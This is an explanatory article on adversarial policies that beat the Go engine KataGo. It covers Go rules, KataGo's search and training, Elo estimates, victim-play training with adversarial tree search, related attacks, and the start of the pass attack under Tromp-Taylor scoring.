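# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman Go programs such as KataGo

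## How Go engines work and why they were thought safe from weak opponents

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays the game well. The best-known examples come from Go, an East Asian board game in which computers overtook the strongest humans in the late 2010s. In November 2022, researchers, most of them at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation FAR AI, showed that such a program could defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine (a program that plays Go). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a later program that loses to human amateurs but wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength.

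Weak players occasionally beat strong ones, but it is much stranger for a weak player to win almost every time. Understanding how strange requires some knowledge of Go and of how an engine picks its moves.

### Stones, liberties and life

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 board. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

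In the diagrams X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point.

```
  White in atari      Black has played a     White alive in the

top-left corner
   . . X . .             . . X . .             . O . O X
   . X O X .             . X . X .             O O O O X
   . . a . .             . . X . .             X X X X X
```

The white group on the right has two liberties, and each is a separate hole, or eye, inside the group. Black would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a black stone in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye stays open. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently alive. Stones that cannot escape capture are dead, even while they remain on the board. Human players agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them. Tromp-Taylor scoring, the computer convention used in these experiments, omits this step.

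When a black group and a white group enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they race to capture each other, and usually the side that runs out of liberties first loses its stones. In some of these positions, called seki, whoever plays first in the shared liberties loses the race, so neither side plays there and both groups survive. A ko is a shape in which the two sides could capture one stone back and forth forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, and a broader version, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

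A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets a point for every point of the board that it occupies or surrounds. White also receives a fixed bonus, the komi, because Black moves first; Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points. A weaker player can start with handicap stones already on the board, and nine is a very large head start. A player who loses a group of 40 stones loses 40 points, and the opponent usually gains the same 40. Because that capture changes the result by about 80 points, an engine can play well for two hundred moves and still lose by misjudging one group.

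### How KataGo picks a move

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in 2019. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone. KataGo is built around a neural network that takes in a board position. Wu describes the network's two main outputs in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, as guesses at the most plausible next moves and an estimate of how likely each player is to win. The policy head produces the guesses, as a probability for every legal move, and the value head produces the estimate.

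The network consists mostly of convolutional layers, which combine information about each point with information about nearby points. Information about the far side of a large group therefore has to cross the board layer by layer. Wu added global pooling layers, which summarise the whole board at once, partly because a ko can make distant parts of the board affect each other.

On top of the network runs Monte Carlo tree search. The search keeps a tree of positions that starts from the current one. In each step, or visit, it walks down the tree, adds one new position at the end, asks the network for an evaluation and feeds that number back into the averages along the path. (The papers also speak of playouts, which for present purposes are the same thing.) One visit means that the network plays with no search at all. At every fork on the way down, the search takes the move c with the highest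 value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\text{visits to all moves at this fork}}}{1+N(c)}$$

where V(c) is the average value of the positions already explored after the move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it and N(c) is the number of visits it has had. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It grows with the policy's probability and shrinks as the visits pile up.

Suppose, in an invented example, that three moves have received 100 visits in total and that V is just the estimated chance of winning. The square root of the total visits is then 10.

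| Move | V | P | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 79 | 1.1 × 0.50 × 10 / 80 = 0.069 | 0.669 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 19 | 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.165 | 0.715 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 3 = 0.073 | 0.473 |

The next visit goes to B, although A has the better average, because the search has visited B less often than the policy's probability warrants. If B's average stays at 0.55, B receives nine visits in a row before the search returns to A. At the opponent's turns in the tree, the search applies the same rule with the sign reversed, which models an opponent who picks the moves that are worst for the engine. When the visits run out, the engine generally plays the move with the most visits.

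Suppose there is also a fourth move, to which the policy head gives a probability of one in a thousand. It has no average yet, so KataGo uses the parent position's average minus a small penalty. With the numbers above, the search makes roughly 30,000 visits before it first tries that move. This is sensible, since nearly all such moves are bad. But the search is not an independent check on the network's judgement, because the network both guides which moves are searched and evaluates the position at the end of each line, unless the game has ended there.

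KataGo learns from games it plays against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy head to match how the search distributed its visits among moves, and the value head to predict the actual winner. Search plays better than the network alone, so learning from it improves the network, which in turn improves the search. KataGo starts from random play and gets stronger by repeating this cycle. A single result per game gives the value head little information, so Wu had the network also predict the final score and who would own each point of the board. These extra predictions help training identify the region that the network misjudged.

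Wu's main training run in 2019 lasted 19 days, used at most 28 Nvidia V100 processors and generated 4.2 million games. The resulting network beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games when both sides had 1,600 playouts a move. Volunteers have since lent their computers to a much longer run. The main victim in Wang and colleagues' experiments is the strongest confidently rated network of 2022, which they call Latest. They estimate that training it took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (days of work by one such processor). KataGo's training site announced the first network of a new, larger type in May 2024.

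### How strong it is, and how anyone knows

Go players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games for every loss, and a player rated 800 points above wins about a hundred. On the scale of goratings.org, which rates professionals, the best human of 2022 was rated 3,845. Wang and colleagues estimate Latest's rating on this scale at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 playouts a move.

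They did not get these figures from matches between Latest and professionals. They went through a chain of other programs.

| Player | Link to the line above | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best human, 2022 | | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype network, 80,000 visits | won 20 of 20 games against four top-30 professionals; assumed to win 90% against the best human | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final network, 80,000 visits | about 150 points stronger | 4,395 |
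| KataGo of 2019, 80,000 visits | slightly ahead of ELF at 1,600 visits; treated as equal | 4,395 |
| KataGo of 2019, 1,600 visits | about 834 points weaker, by extrapolation | 3,561 |
| Latest, no search | won 27 of 3,200 games, about 823 points weaker | 2,738 |

Eight playouts add about 325 points to that rating, bringing it to 3,063, which is among the world's top 500. With 512 playouts, the gain is about 1,762 points.

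The anchor is uncertain, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A record of 20 wins in 20 games is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true win rate as low as 83%, and the professionals ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th at the time. An 83% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 277 points instead of 400, so every rating that depends on the anchor would fall by about 120 points. Latest with 512 playouts would still be rated more than 500 points above the best human.

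A more troubling problem is that every line of the table assumes Elo differences add up. If A is 300 points above B and B is 300 above C, then A should be 600 above C. In other words, skill is assumed to be transitive. Engine developers already had reason to doubt this. In January 2021, in Yamashita's mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github*, Rémi Coulom compared two versions of his engine CrazyStone on a server where engines play each other for ratings. The versions ran the same network on the same hardware three years apart, but their ratings differed by about 450 points. Coulom suspected that the mix of opponents had changed and that the Elo model fitted such data badly. An error of that size would remove most of the margin between Latest with 512 playouts and human level, but not all of it. For Latest without search, it could make the difference between a strong amateur and a solid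 professional.

Some independent evidence supports the lower figure. On the online server KGS, bots running a slightly earlier network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among humans in Europe's top 100. Online rankings are weak evidence, because people play less carefully online, some cheat, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly until they learn its habits. The body of Wang and colleagues' paper rates the searchless network higher than the appendix does, describing it as competitive with top professionals. The appendix's estimate is safer to rely on because it comes with a supporting argument.

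How much search KataGo needs to be superhuman depends on the network. Wang and colleagues put the threshold for Latest at about 128 playouts a move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put it at 64 visits for a stronger network from December 2023. They rate that network at 3,951 with 64 visits, compared with a human record of 3,877 as of May 2024. They calculated this rating by adding to the earlier paper's rating of 2,738, so any errors in the chain of estimates behind that figure carry over.

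### Why a weak opponent should have had no chance

Nobody thought KataGo played perfectly. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and Wang and colleagues assume that any engine must have weak spots. But in self-play, an engine plays millions of games against an opponent of exactly its own strength that profits from every mistake. An exploit that is easy to find should turn up in those games, and training should then remove it. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it, gives image classifiers partial protection for a similar reason, and self-play already provides a Go engine with an adversary.

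Game theory seemed to support this belief. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in full and has prepared specifically for it. A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which the best-prepared opponent can beat that value, and at equilibrium it is zero. Wang and colleagues cite results, the oldest from 1951, proving that idealised forms of self-play converge to such an equilibrium. In the classical form, fictitious play, each side always finds the best reply to the average of the other's past play.

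KataGo's training resembles this only loosely. Its network is finite, its search finds only an approximate best reply, and it plays against the current network rather than the average of all past ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest self cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, never settling on a sound strategy even though each new one beats the last. Whether self-play makes KataGo hard to exploit therefore depends heavily on whether high-level Go has similar cycles.

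In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that rock-paper-scissors loops mostly disappear among the strongest strategies. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of these loops among strategies of that skill. The top is thick in the middle and narrow at both ends. Near the tip, few styles can counter one another, and the stronger player wins.

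Czarnecki and colleagues prove a theorem about the thick middle of the spinning top. Two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are playing, then steer the game to whatever result a table prescribes for that pair. If each player can send n bits this way before the result is settled, then for any table of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, the game has a set of strategies that matches it. This includes a table in which the strategies form one long loop, each beating the next. Noughts and crosses has room for 5.58 bits, which gives 47 strategies. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it has a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use any of them, which is why Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle of the top.

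No such proof exists for the narrow tip. Czarnecki and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish the overall shape, and they support it with experiments on nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, based on more than 10,000 games between people on a public server. But people on a game server play many different opponents. None of them has spent months learning to beat a single opponent who never adapts, so a strategy of that kind could exist without appearing in such data.

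The theory makes a testable claim. In its strict version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a loop can exist only within a layer. A program that reliably beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat forms a loop with them. All three players would then have to belong to the same layer, and if that layer is anywhere near the tip, the tip is not narrow.

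Czarnecki and colleagues mention some warning signs from other games. Human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and the makers of AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, had trained special "exploiter" agents as part of its league. They suggest that loops may trouble learning algorithms more than they trouble people. Go still looked like a favourable case. Tseng and colleagues list the reasons: the engines are far above human level, an attacker can only play legal moves, and robustness does not reduce ordinary strength because winning is the only aim. KataGo also searches ahead, unlike an image classifier. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had found the flaws that they later exploited.

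### Cracks that were already visible

Engine developers did know of particular weaknesses, and the oldest is the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One side puts a stone in atari. The owner extends it and gains a second liberty, the attacker takes that liberty away, and the pattern repeats one step further along the diagonal. This can go on for dozens of moves until the fleeing stones reach the edge of the board and die, or reach a friendly stone and escape, which usually leaves the attacker's position badly damaged. The players have almost no choices along the way, but the outcome can depend on one stone in the opposite corner, and a network has to predict it without playing the moves out.

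In the 2021 thread, Wu reported that every open replication of AlphaZero he had looked at had some trouble with ladders. Tens of thousands of playouts were usually enough to avoid disaster. With fewer, engines that were otherwise superhuman could lose immediately, and Wu attached a game in which Leela Zero, a volunteer-trained engine, did so with 2,000 playouts a move. Coulom described a clearer case, in which a version of CrazyStone limited to 15 playouts a move had beaten a late Leela Zero network twice with nearly the same ladder in the opening. This repeatable weakness let a handicapped engine beat a strong one almost two years before the adversarial programs, but the participants discussed it mainly as a nuisance for the rating system.

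In KataGo, Wu handled ladders with a short piece of conventional code that reads out each one and gives the network the result as an extra input. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have no such code because their makers wanted to build in as little human Go knowledge as possible. The ladder code also makes the rating chain slightly less certain, because KataGo's advantage over ELF at 1,600 playouts may come partly from ladders and so might not carry over to 80,000.

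Engines have a related difficulty with very large groups. They occasionally miss that they or their opponent can capture one, even when an intermediate human would see it at once. KataGo's network therefore receives markers for every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so it does not have to work out that a group is in atari. Wu nonetheless thought that raw liberty counts help less than one would hope in large capturing races. Some liberties take several moves to fill, others belong to both sides, and a chain of loosely linked stones may count as several groups although it lives or dies as one. The weakness persists. According to an April 2025 entry on the KataGo site's *Extra Networks* page, neural networks in Go are weak in situations with very large groups or capturing races, and small networks are weaker still.

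Engines also had trouble in the opening. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner, and Wu considers the one called Mi Yuting's flying dagger by far the most complicated in common use. He counted at least five or six enormous blind spots in its variations. An engine that seldom enters the sequence in self-play never learns it, and an opponent can then steer the game there. The Leela Zero networks of early 2021 consistently preferred one losing line, so an opponent could beat them repeatedly from the opening by playing into it. KataGo had been vulnerable too. Wu dealt with this by adding a large collection of variations to its training, and Tseng and colleagues report that about 14% of KataGo's self-play games now begin from positions that rarely arise otherwise.

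Wu had tried the same approach on a single position, Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical collection of Go problems. The problem is famously hard, and no modern engine could solve it. Wu trained KataGo on it for a week with 28 processors and started about 70% of the games from positions in the problem, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

Mirror play is a cruder tactic in which one player copies every move of the other on the diagonally opposite side of the board. Engines have no special training against it, but over a long game a good ordinary move will usually break the symmetry by chance, so the tactic wins only occasionally.

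Each of these repairs began after someone had identified the flaw. Wang and colleagues object to the ladder code because nobody can write an input feature for a flaw that nobody has noticed. Their list of known failures also includes ring-shaped groups, with a conjecture by Wu about the cause. But such groups are very rare in normal play, and the researchers did not know of the weakness until their program was already winning with it.

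## How a program is trained to beat one particular engine

The attack on KataGo grew out of work on simulated robots. Programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) were already known to be easy to fool, but most attacks tampered with their input, for example by adding faint noise to an image. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can seldom do that. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by walking into view but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. They proposed a stricter threat model (a statement of what an attacker can do and know), in which the attacker controls one of the players and can take only the actions open to any player.

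In one of the games Gleave and colleagues tested, a humanoid robot tries to run to a finish line while another tries to block it. They took a runner that had trained for at least 680 million timesteps against earlier versions of its opponent, froze it so that it could no longer learn, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million timesteps. The ordinary blocker stops this runner in 47% of games. The new one stops it in 86%, though it never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner, whose input includes the positions of the blocker's joints, starts to move badly.

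To check this explanation, they fed the runner a fixed, typical reading in place of the blocker's real position. Unable to see the blocker, the runner did worse against the ordinary one, losing 78% of games, but beat the contorted one 99% of the time. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner. The method was less successful in a sumo game, where a fallen robot loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel, and did very well against one victim but worse than ordinary opponents against two others.

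Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. If the victim never changes, its replies are just part of the environment, and a game for two players becomes a decision problem for one. Write T(s, a, b) for the state that follows when the adversary does a and the victim does b in state s. The adversary then faces the one-player rule

$$T_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=T(s,a,b),\qquad b\ \text{drawn from the victim's fixed policy at}\ s$$

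and any standard reinforcement-learning method can look for the best a. The endless chase through rock, paper and scissors that can trouble self-play does not arise, because the target stands still. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption as realistic. Where safety matters, developers normally test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. A downloaded Go engine does not learn from its games either.

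### What the attacker knows, and what a win proves

Wang and colleagues kept this threat model for Go but gave the attacker more information. Gleave and colleagues' attackers had black-box access and saw only the victim's actions. The attacker in the KataGo work has gray-box access, which means it can put any position into the victim's network and read the output, but cannot inspect the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The researchers chose this limit even though KataGo's weights are public. It makes the result relevant to commercial engines that an attacker can run but not inspect.

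Exploitability, which the previous section described in words, has a compact definition. Let π be the victim's strategy, v(π, σ) its average result against an opponent who plays σ, and v* its average result when both sides play perfectly. Then

$$E(\pi)=v^{*}-\min_{\sigma}v(\pi,\sigma)$$

The minimum is taken over every possible opponent, and nobody can calculate it for a game as large as Go. A trained adversary is one particular σ. It can't lower the victim's score more than the best possible opponent would, so its results give a lower bound on E. Suppose that a win counts 1 and a loss 0, ties are impossible, and each player takes Black in half the games. Under perfect play, each player then averages 0.5. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, the victim averages 0.03, so its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

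A trained exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is, and the true figure can be much higher. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters for games in which they could also calculate the exact figure. Against a poker player that always calls, their exploiter won 1.61 betting units a game, while the best possible opponent wins 2.33. In chess, they could exploit a network taken from an early point in its training, but not the same network after twice as much training or more. This doesn't show that the later network was sound, because Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never happened to win a first game and so had nothing to learn from.

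A high exploitability figure can also mislead, because it doesn't show how hard the winning line of play is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the adversary's computing time, in training and in play, alongside its win rate. If only win rate counted, someone could "attack" KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply.

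### Training against a frozen engine

The adversary's network starts with random weights because the threat model forbids copying the victim's, and because Wang and colleagues wanted the adversary to explore for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. The starting weights seem to influence which weakness the adversary finds. In a side experiment, they began from an early KataGo network and trained against Defended Latest, a version of the victim hard-coded not to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary learned to set up seki positions, in which Defended Latest could not pass and had to make a losing move. The same adversary lost to the ordinary Latest, which passed instead.

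The network is also small, with six blocks of layers and 96 channels per block, compared with 40 blocks of 256 channels in Latest. One evaluation takes about 1/48 as much computation. KataGo's own networks of this size come from the first stage of its training, when it was still weak.

Training follows the same cycle as KataGo's, except that the adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of itself, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. The adversary plays complete games, using 600 search visits for each of its own moves, and its network then learns from the game records. The training data includes only positions where it was the adversary's turn, because a network that also learned from the victim's turns would learn to imitate the victim. Since every game is against the same engine, the value head learns to estimate the chance of beating that engine, regardless of how a sound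 player might play from the same position.

Most other settings came from KataGo. About 35% of the games used the full 19-by-19 board, and the rest used smaller boards, down to 7-by-7. The researchers switched off handicap games and random changes of komi, which make KataGo more useful for teaching but don't help an attack.

A network that starts with random weights loses every game to a strong engine, so its value head can't learn from the results which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets help because the final score and the ownership of each point still vary between lost games. A curriculum helps more. The adversary first plays weak versions of the victim and moves on to stronger ones when it wins often enough. KataGo's developers have published the networks from its whole training history, so opponents of increasing strength were already available.

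| | First adversary (pass attack) | Second adversary (cyclic attack) |
|---|---|---|
| First opponent | Checkpoint 127, about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training | Checkpoint 39, a six-block network |
| Rule against early passing | No | Yes, at every stage |
| Networks faced without search | 6, ending with Latest | 11, ending with Defended Latest |
| Stages with search | None | 17, from 2 to 131,072 visits a move |
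| Win rate needed to move up | 50% | 50%, then 75% once the victim has 2 visits |

In the 17 stages with search, the victim's visits mostly double from one stage to the next. These late stages take a lot of computing because the victim's search has to run in every training game, which helps explain why the second adversary took about 14% as much computing as Latest.

Most of the evidence suggests that the adversary does not learn tricks against weak networks and then refine them against strong ones. An attack that beat checkpoint 39 early in training worked poorly against checkpoint 127 and Latest, and the finished adversary did poorly against checkpoint 39. The early stages probably help more by giving the adversary wins to learn from than by giving it tricks to reuse. Without those wins, it could end up like the chess exploiter that found nothing to learn from.

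### Searching with the victim's own replies

KataGo's ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as KataGo does and picks the reply that is worst for KataGo. An adversary using this search would never set a trap, because the simulated opponent would always avoid it. Wang and colleagues replaced the search with adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), which treats the two players differently.

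When the adversary is to move, the tree search chooses a move using the selection rule from the previous section. When the victim is to move, the search runs the victim's network on the position and samples a reply from the resulting probabilities. If the victim's policy head gives a move 80%, the search picks it about four times out of five, even if it is a terrible move.

The averages change as well. Each position x in the tree has a weight

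$$w(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the adversary is to move at } x\\ 1 & \text{if the game has ended at } x\\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game goes on}\end{cases}$$

and the value of a move c is the weighted average over all positions in the tree from c downwards:

$$V_{\text{adv}}(c)=\frac{\sum_{x} w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_{x} w(x)}$$

Here V̂(x) is the estimate of the adversary's value head, or the actual result if the game has ended. The same weights apply to the visit counts in the selection rule and to the final choice of move. A likely reason for the zero weight is that the adversary's network never trains on positions where the victim is to move, so its estimates there would be poor. A finished game has a known result, so it counts regardless of who would have moved next.

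In an invented example of how this works, the adversary can choose between a solid move, A, and a trap, B. Move A leaves it a 30% chance of winning whatever the victim replies. The percentages at the right are the adversary's chances of winning after each reply.

```
adversary to move
  |
  +-- A (solid) ---- any reply ------------------ 30%
  |
  +-- B (trap) ----- victim sees the trap -------  5%
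               |
               +---- victim misses the trap ----- 95%
```

In an ordinary search, most visits below B go to the reply that refutes the trap, so B's average falls towards 0.05 and the search plays A.

Now suppose that the victim's policy head gives the refutation a probability of 20% and the mistake 80%. After a while the tree below B holds ten positions where the adversary is to move, two of them after the refutation and eight after the mistake. B's value is then

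$$\frac{2\times 0.05+8\times 0.95}{10}=0.77$$

and the search plays B. The position immediately after B is also in the tree, but the victim is to move there, so it counts for nothing. If it did count, with an estimate of 0.10, the average would fall to 0.71.

B is the better choice if the victim finds the refutation less than about 72% of the time. A victim without search finds it in only 20% of games. But if the real victim searches and therefore finds it in 90% of games, B is worth only 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, less than half as much as A. An adversary that predicts the victim's replies from the policy head alone would still estimate B's value at 0.77 and play into a bad position.

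### Four ways to predict the victim

Wang and colleagues describe four versions of the search, which differ only in how they predict the victim's reply.

| Version | Prediction of the reply | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | A draw from the victim's policy head | Almost exact for a victim without search; too weak a model of a victim with search | One network evaluation |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, averaged over rotated and mirrored copies of the board | Closer to how KataGo really plays without search | Up to 8 evaluations |
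| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | A fresh run of the victim's own search | As good as possible if the run is as long as the victim's; some randomness remains | Multiplied by the number of victim visits simulated |
| A-MCTS-VM (victim model) | A draw from a copy of the victim's network, retrained on the victim's moves against the adversary | Could pick up the habits of a victim with search | As for A-MCTS-S in play, plus a second network to train |

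The averaging in A-MCTS-S++ imitates KataGo. At the start of each search, and whenever it plays without search, KataGo evaluates several of the eight possible rotations and reflections of the board and averages the results. Including this averaging in A-MCTS-S++ brought no measurable gain.

A-MCTS-R takes too much computation to use in full. An adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million visits for a single move against a victim with 4,096. A-MCTS-VM remained a proposal, and it breaks the gray-box rule because retraining a copy of the victim requires the victim's weights. An attacker could train the model from scratch instead, but Wang and colleagues expect that to take a very large number of games.

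The researchers therefore trained both adversaries with A-MCTS-S, the version that needs the least compute, even when the victim in the training games was searching 131,072 visits a move. The adversary's search then modeled the victim incorrectly, but its network still learned from the real games and could come to prefer positions where the trap works even on a victim that looks ahead. The results fit this account. The first adversary, trained only against victims without search, won 15% of its games when Latest had 8 visits, and 88% when the same network used A-MCTS-R at playing time. The finished second adversary, trained against heavy search, gained no advantage from A-MCTS-R at any setting the researchers had enough compute to test, up to 128 victim visits.

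At much higher settings, the wrong model seems to make the adversary lose some games. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 games between the second adversary and a victim with a million visits a move, of which the adversary lost nine. A Go expert on the team found that in five of those nine, the adversary had reached a winning position and then lost it. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of the five and let A-MCTS-R choose the move. Simulating 10 victim visits was enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three, 10,000 in four and 100,000 in all five. Even rough simulations are therefore useful, and they take relatively little compute. At 100 simulated visits, the adversary uses about 60,000 extra visits on a move, while the victim uses a million. Five positions chosen from lost games cannot show how much the overall win rate would rise.

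### Telling an exploit from better play

A program that beats KataGo may simply be better at Go, for example because someone found a more efficient training method and built a stronger engine on a fraction of KataGo's budget. Wang and colleagues say this might be an important result, but they would hesitate to call it an attack. They wanted evidence of a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. The robots had already formed such a loop. The contorted blocker beat a runner that could see it but lost to a blindfolded runner that was otherwise worse.

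One of the researchers, a Go novice, played both adversaries. The novice beat the first easily and the second by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play the second adversary on the server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo would easily beat a player of that rank.

One could object that the adversary was preparing for the wrong opponent in these games, because it predicted the humans' replies with Latest's network. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better model of people would not have helped much, because their adversaries often fail even against other KataGo networks. A stronger answer is that ordinary engines also predict human replies badly, since they assume that the human plays like an engine, yet they still beat beginners, and a program that beat KataGo through good general play would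 have done the same.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, developed nearly the same method while studying how to measure exploitability. Their exploiter also learns in the style of AlphaZero, and its search also draws the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy. Their work first appeared in 2020, and Wang and colleagues treat the expanded 2022 version as concurrent with their own. Wang and colleagues report that the exploiter in the 2022 version beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica did not search and in 65% when it had 800 visits per move. The exploiter's training curriculum varied how much the victim searched, but did not move through successive checkpoints of the victim.

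The 65% is more impressive if the replica was strong, but its strength is hard to establish because it is DeepMind's private program and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate its rating through chains of other programs, on a scale where the best human of 2022 stood at 3,845. A chain through the old engine GnuGo gives about 3,174, roughly the world's top 300. Chains through another engine, Pachi, give 3,419 or 3,813, depending on its settings. A chain through the early AlphaGo programs puts the replica slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2016. These estimates differ by more than 600 points, so the replica may or may not have been superhuman.

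In the 2020 experiments, also against a version of AlphaZero that the researchers had trained, the exploiter won because of how the games were scored. It kept playing until the board was almost full, then both sides passed, and the computer scored the game as a win for the exploiter. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's policy head had given passing such a low probability that the search barely explored it until the end, and the value head then rated the pass as a certain win. In one game, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

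### Adding stones instead of playing

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues attacked Go engines without playing against them. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory one side already controlled. Then they checked whether the engine still found a good move.

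The hard part is making sure that the added stones are meaningless. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. An added stone counts as meaningless if it changes the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 10 percentage points, which makes it equivalent to a pass. The attack succeeds if the engine chose a sound move in the original position but now chooses one that lowers its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. Because the same stones might also cause the examiner to misjudge the position, they made it consider the move that had been best before the stones were added. The search runs backwards from the end of each game, and a quick preliminary check discards more than 99% of the candidates before the examiner evaluates them.

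Adding two stones produced a losing move from KataGo without search in all 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. With 50 visits the rate was 68%, and with a single added stone 21%. These rates count a game as a success if any of its candidate positions, about 600,000 per game on average, produces a losing move. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 visits is too few to make even Latest superhuman.

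Many of the mistakes were crude. Three amateurs looked at 100 examples and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could recognise every mistake made by a network without search, but only 70% of those made by an engine with search.

Wang and colleagues object that such positions could not come about in a game against the engine. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the history in these tests implies that KataGo has just chosen to waste a move. An attacker who could force KataGo to waste moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. They found that the engines often went wrong because they relied too heavily on the latest move, and in one example KataGo could find the right answer once the history showed a different last move. But the misleading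 history accounts for at most part of the weakness, since adding two stones still worked in 89% of games, down from 100%, when the researchers averaged the policy over two orderings of the moves.

Lan and colleagues also had a different purpose. They think an engine that has really learned Go should be able to play sensibly from any legal position, as a human can. They chose mistakes that a beginner can recognise, so that nobody has to rely on a stronger engine to identify them. By that standard, the positions are a fair test however they arose. The positions do not show that an opponent could exploit these mistakes, and Lan and colleagues admit that they had found no systematic way to steer an engine into such a position.

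They suggested that a trained adversary might beat KataGo, but denied that the first attack had done so. They wrote that the first adversary won only because Tromp-Taylor scoring left dead stones on the board, and that it lost by any realistic judgement. This criticism does not apply to the second adversary, published in January 2023, because it captures KataGo's stones.

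## The pass attack of November 2022

Lan and colleagues objected that the first adversary won only because dead stones stayed on the board when the computer counted the finished game. The attack works only under that way of counting.

### Counting the board as it stands

Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that reaches only their colour. A point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. Players don't remove dead stones at the end, so they have to capture any they want off the board before then.

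A few stray stones can therefore keep a very large territory from counting. In an invented position, Black, the adversary, has 60 stones and White has 70. Thirty of Black's stones wall off a corner containing 30 empty points. The other 30 are scattered over the rest of the board, where White is far stronger and could capture them all. The remaining 201 empty points reach both colours.

| | Black, as it stands | White, as it stands | Black, dead stones removed | White, dead stones removed |
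|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 60 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Empty points that reach only this colour | 30 | 0 | 30 | 231 |
| Total on the board | 90 | 70 | 60 | 301 |
| With komi of 6.5 | 90 | 76.5 | 60 | 307.5 |

If both players pass now, Black wins by 13.5 points. Two human players, however, would agree that the scattered stones are dead, so White would win by 247.5 points.

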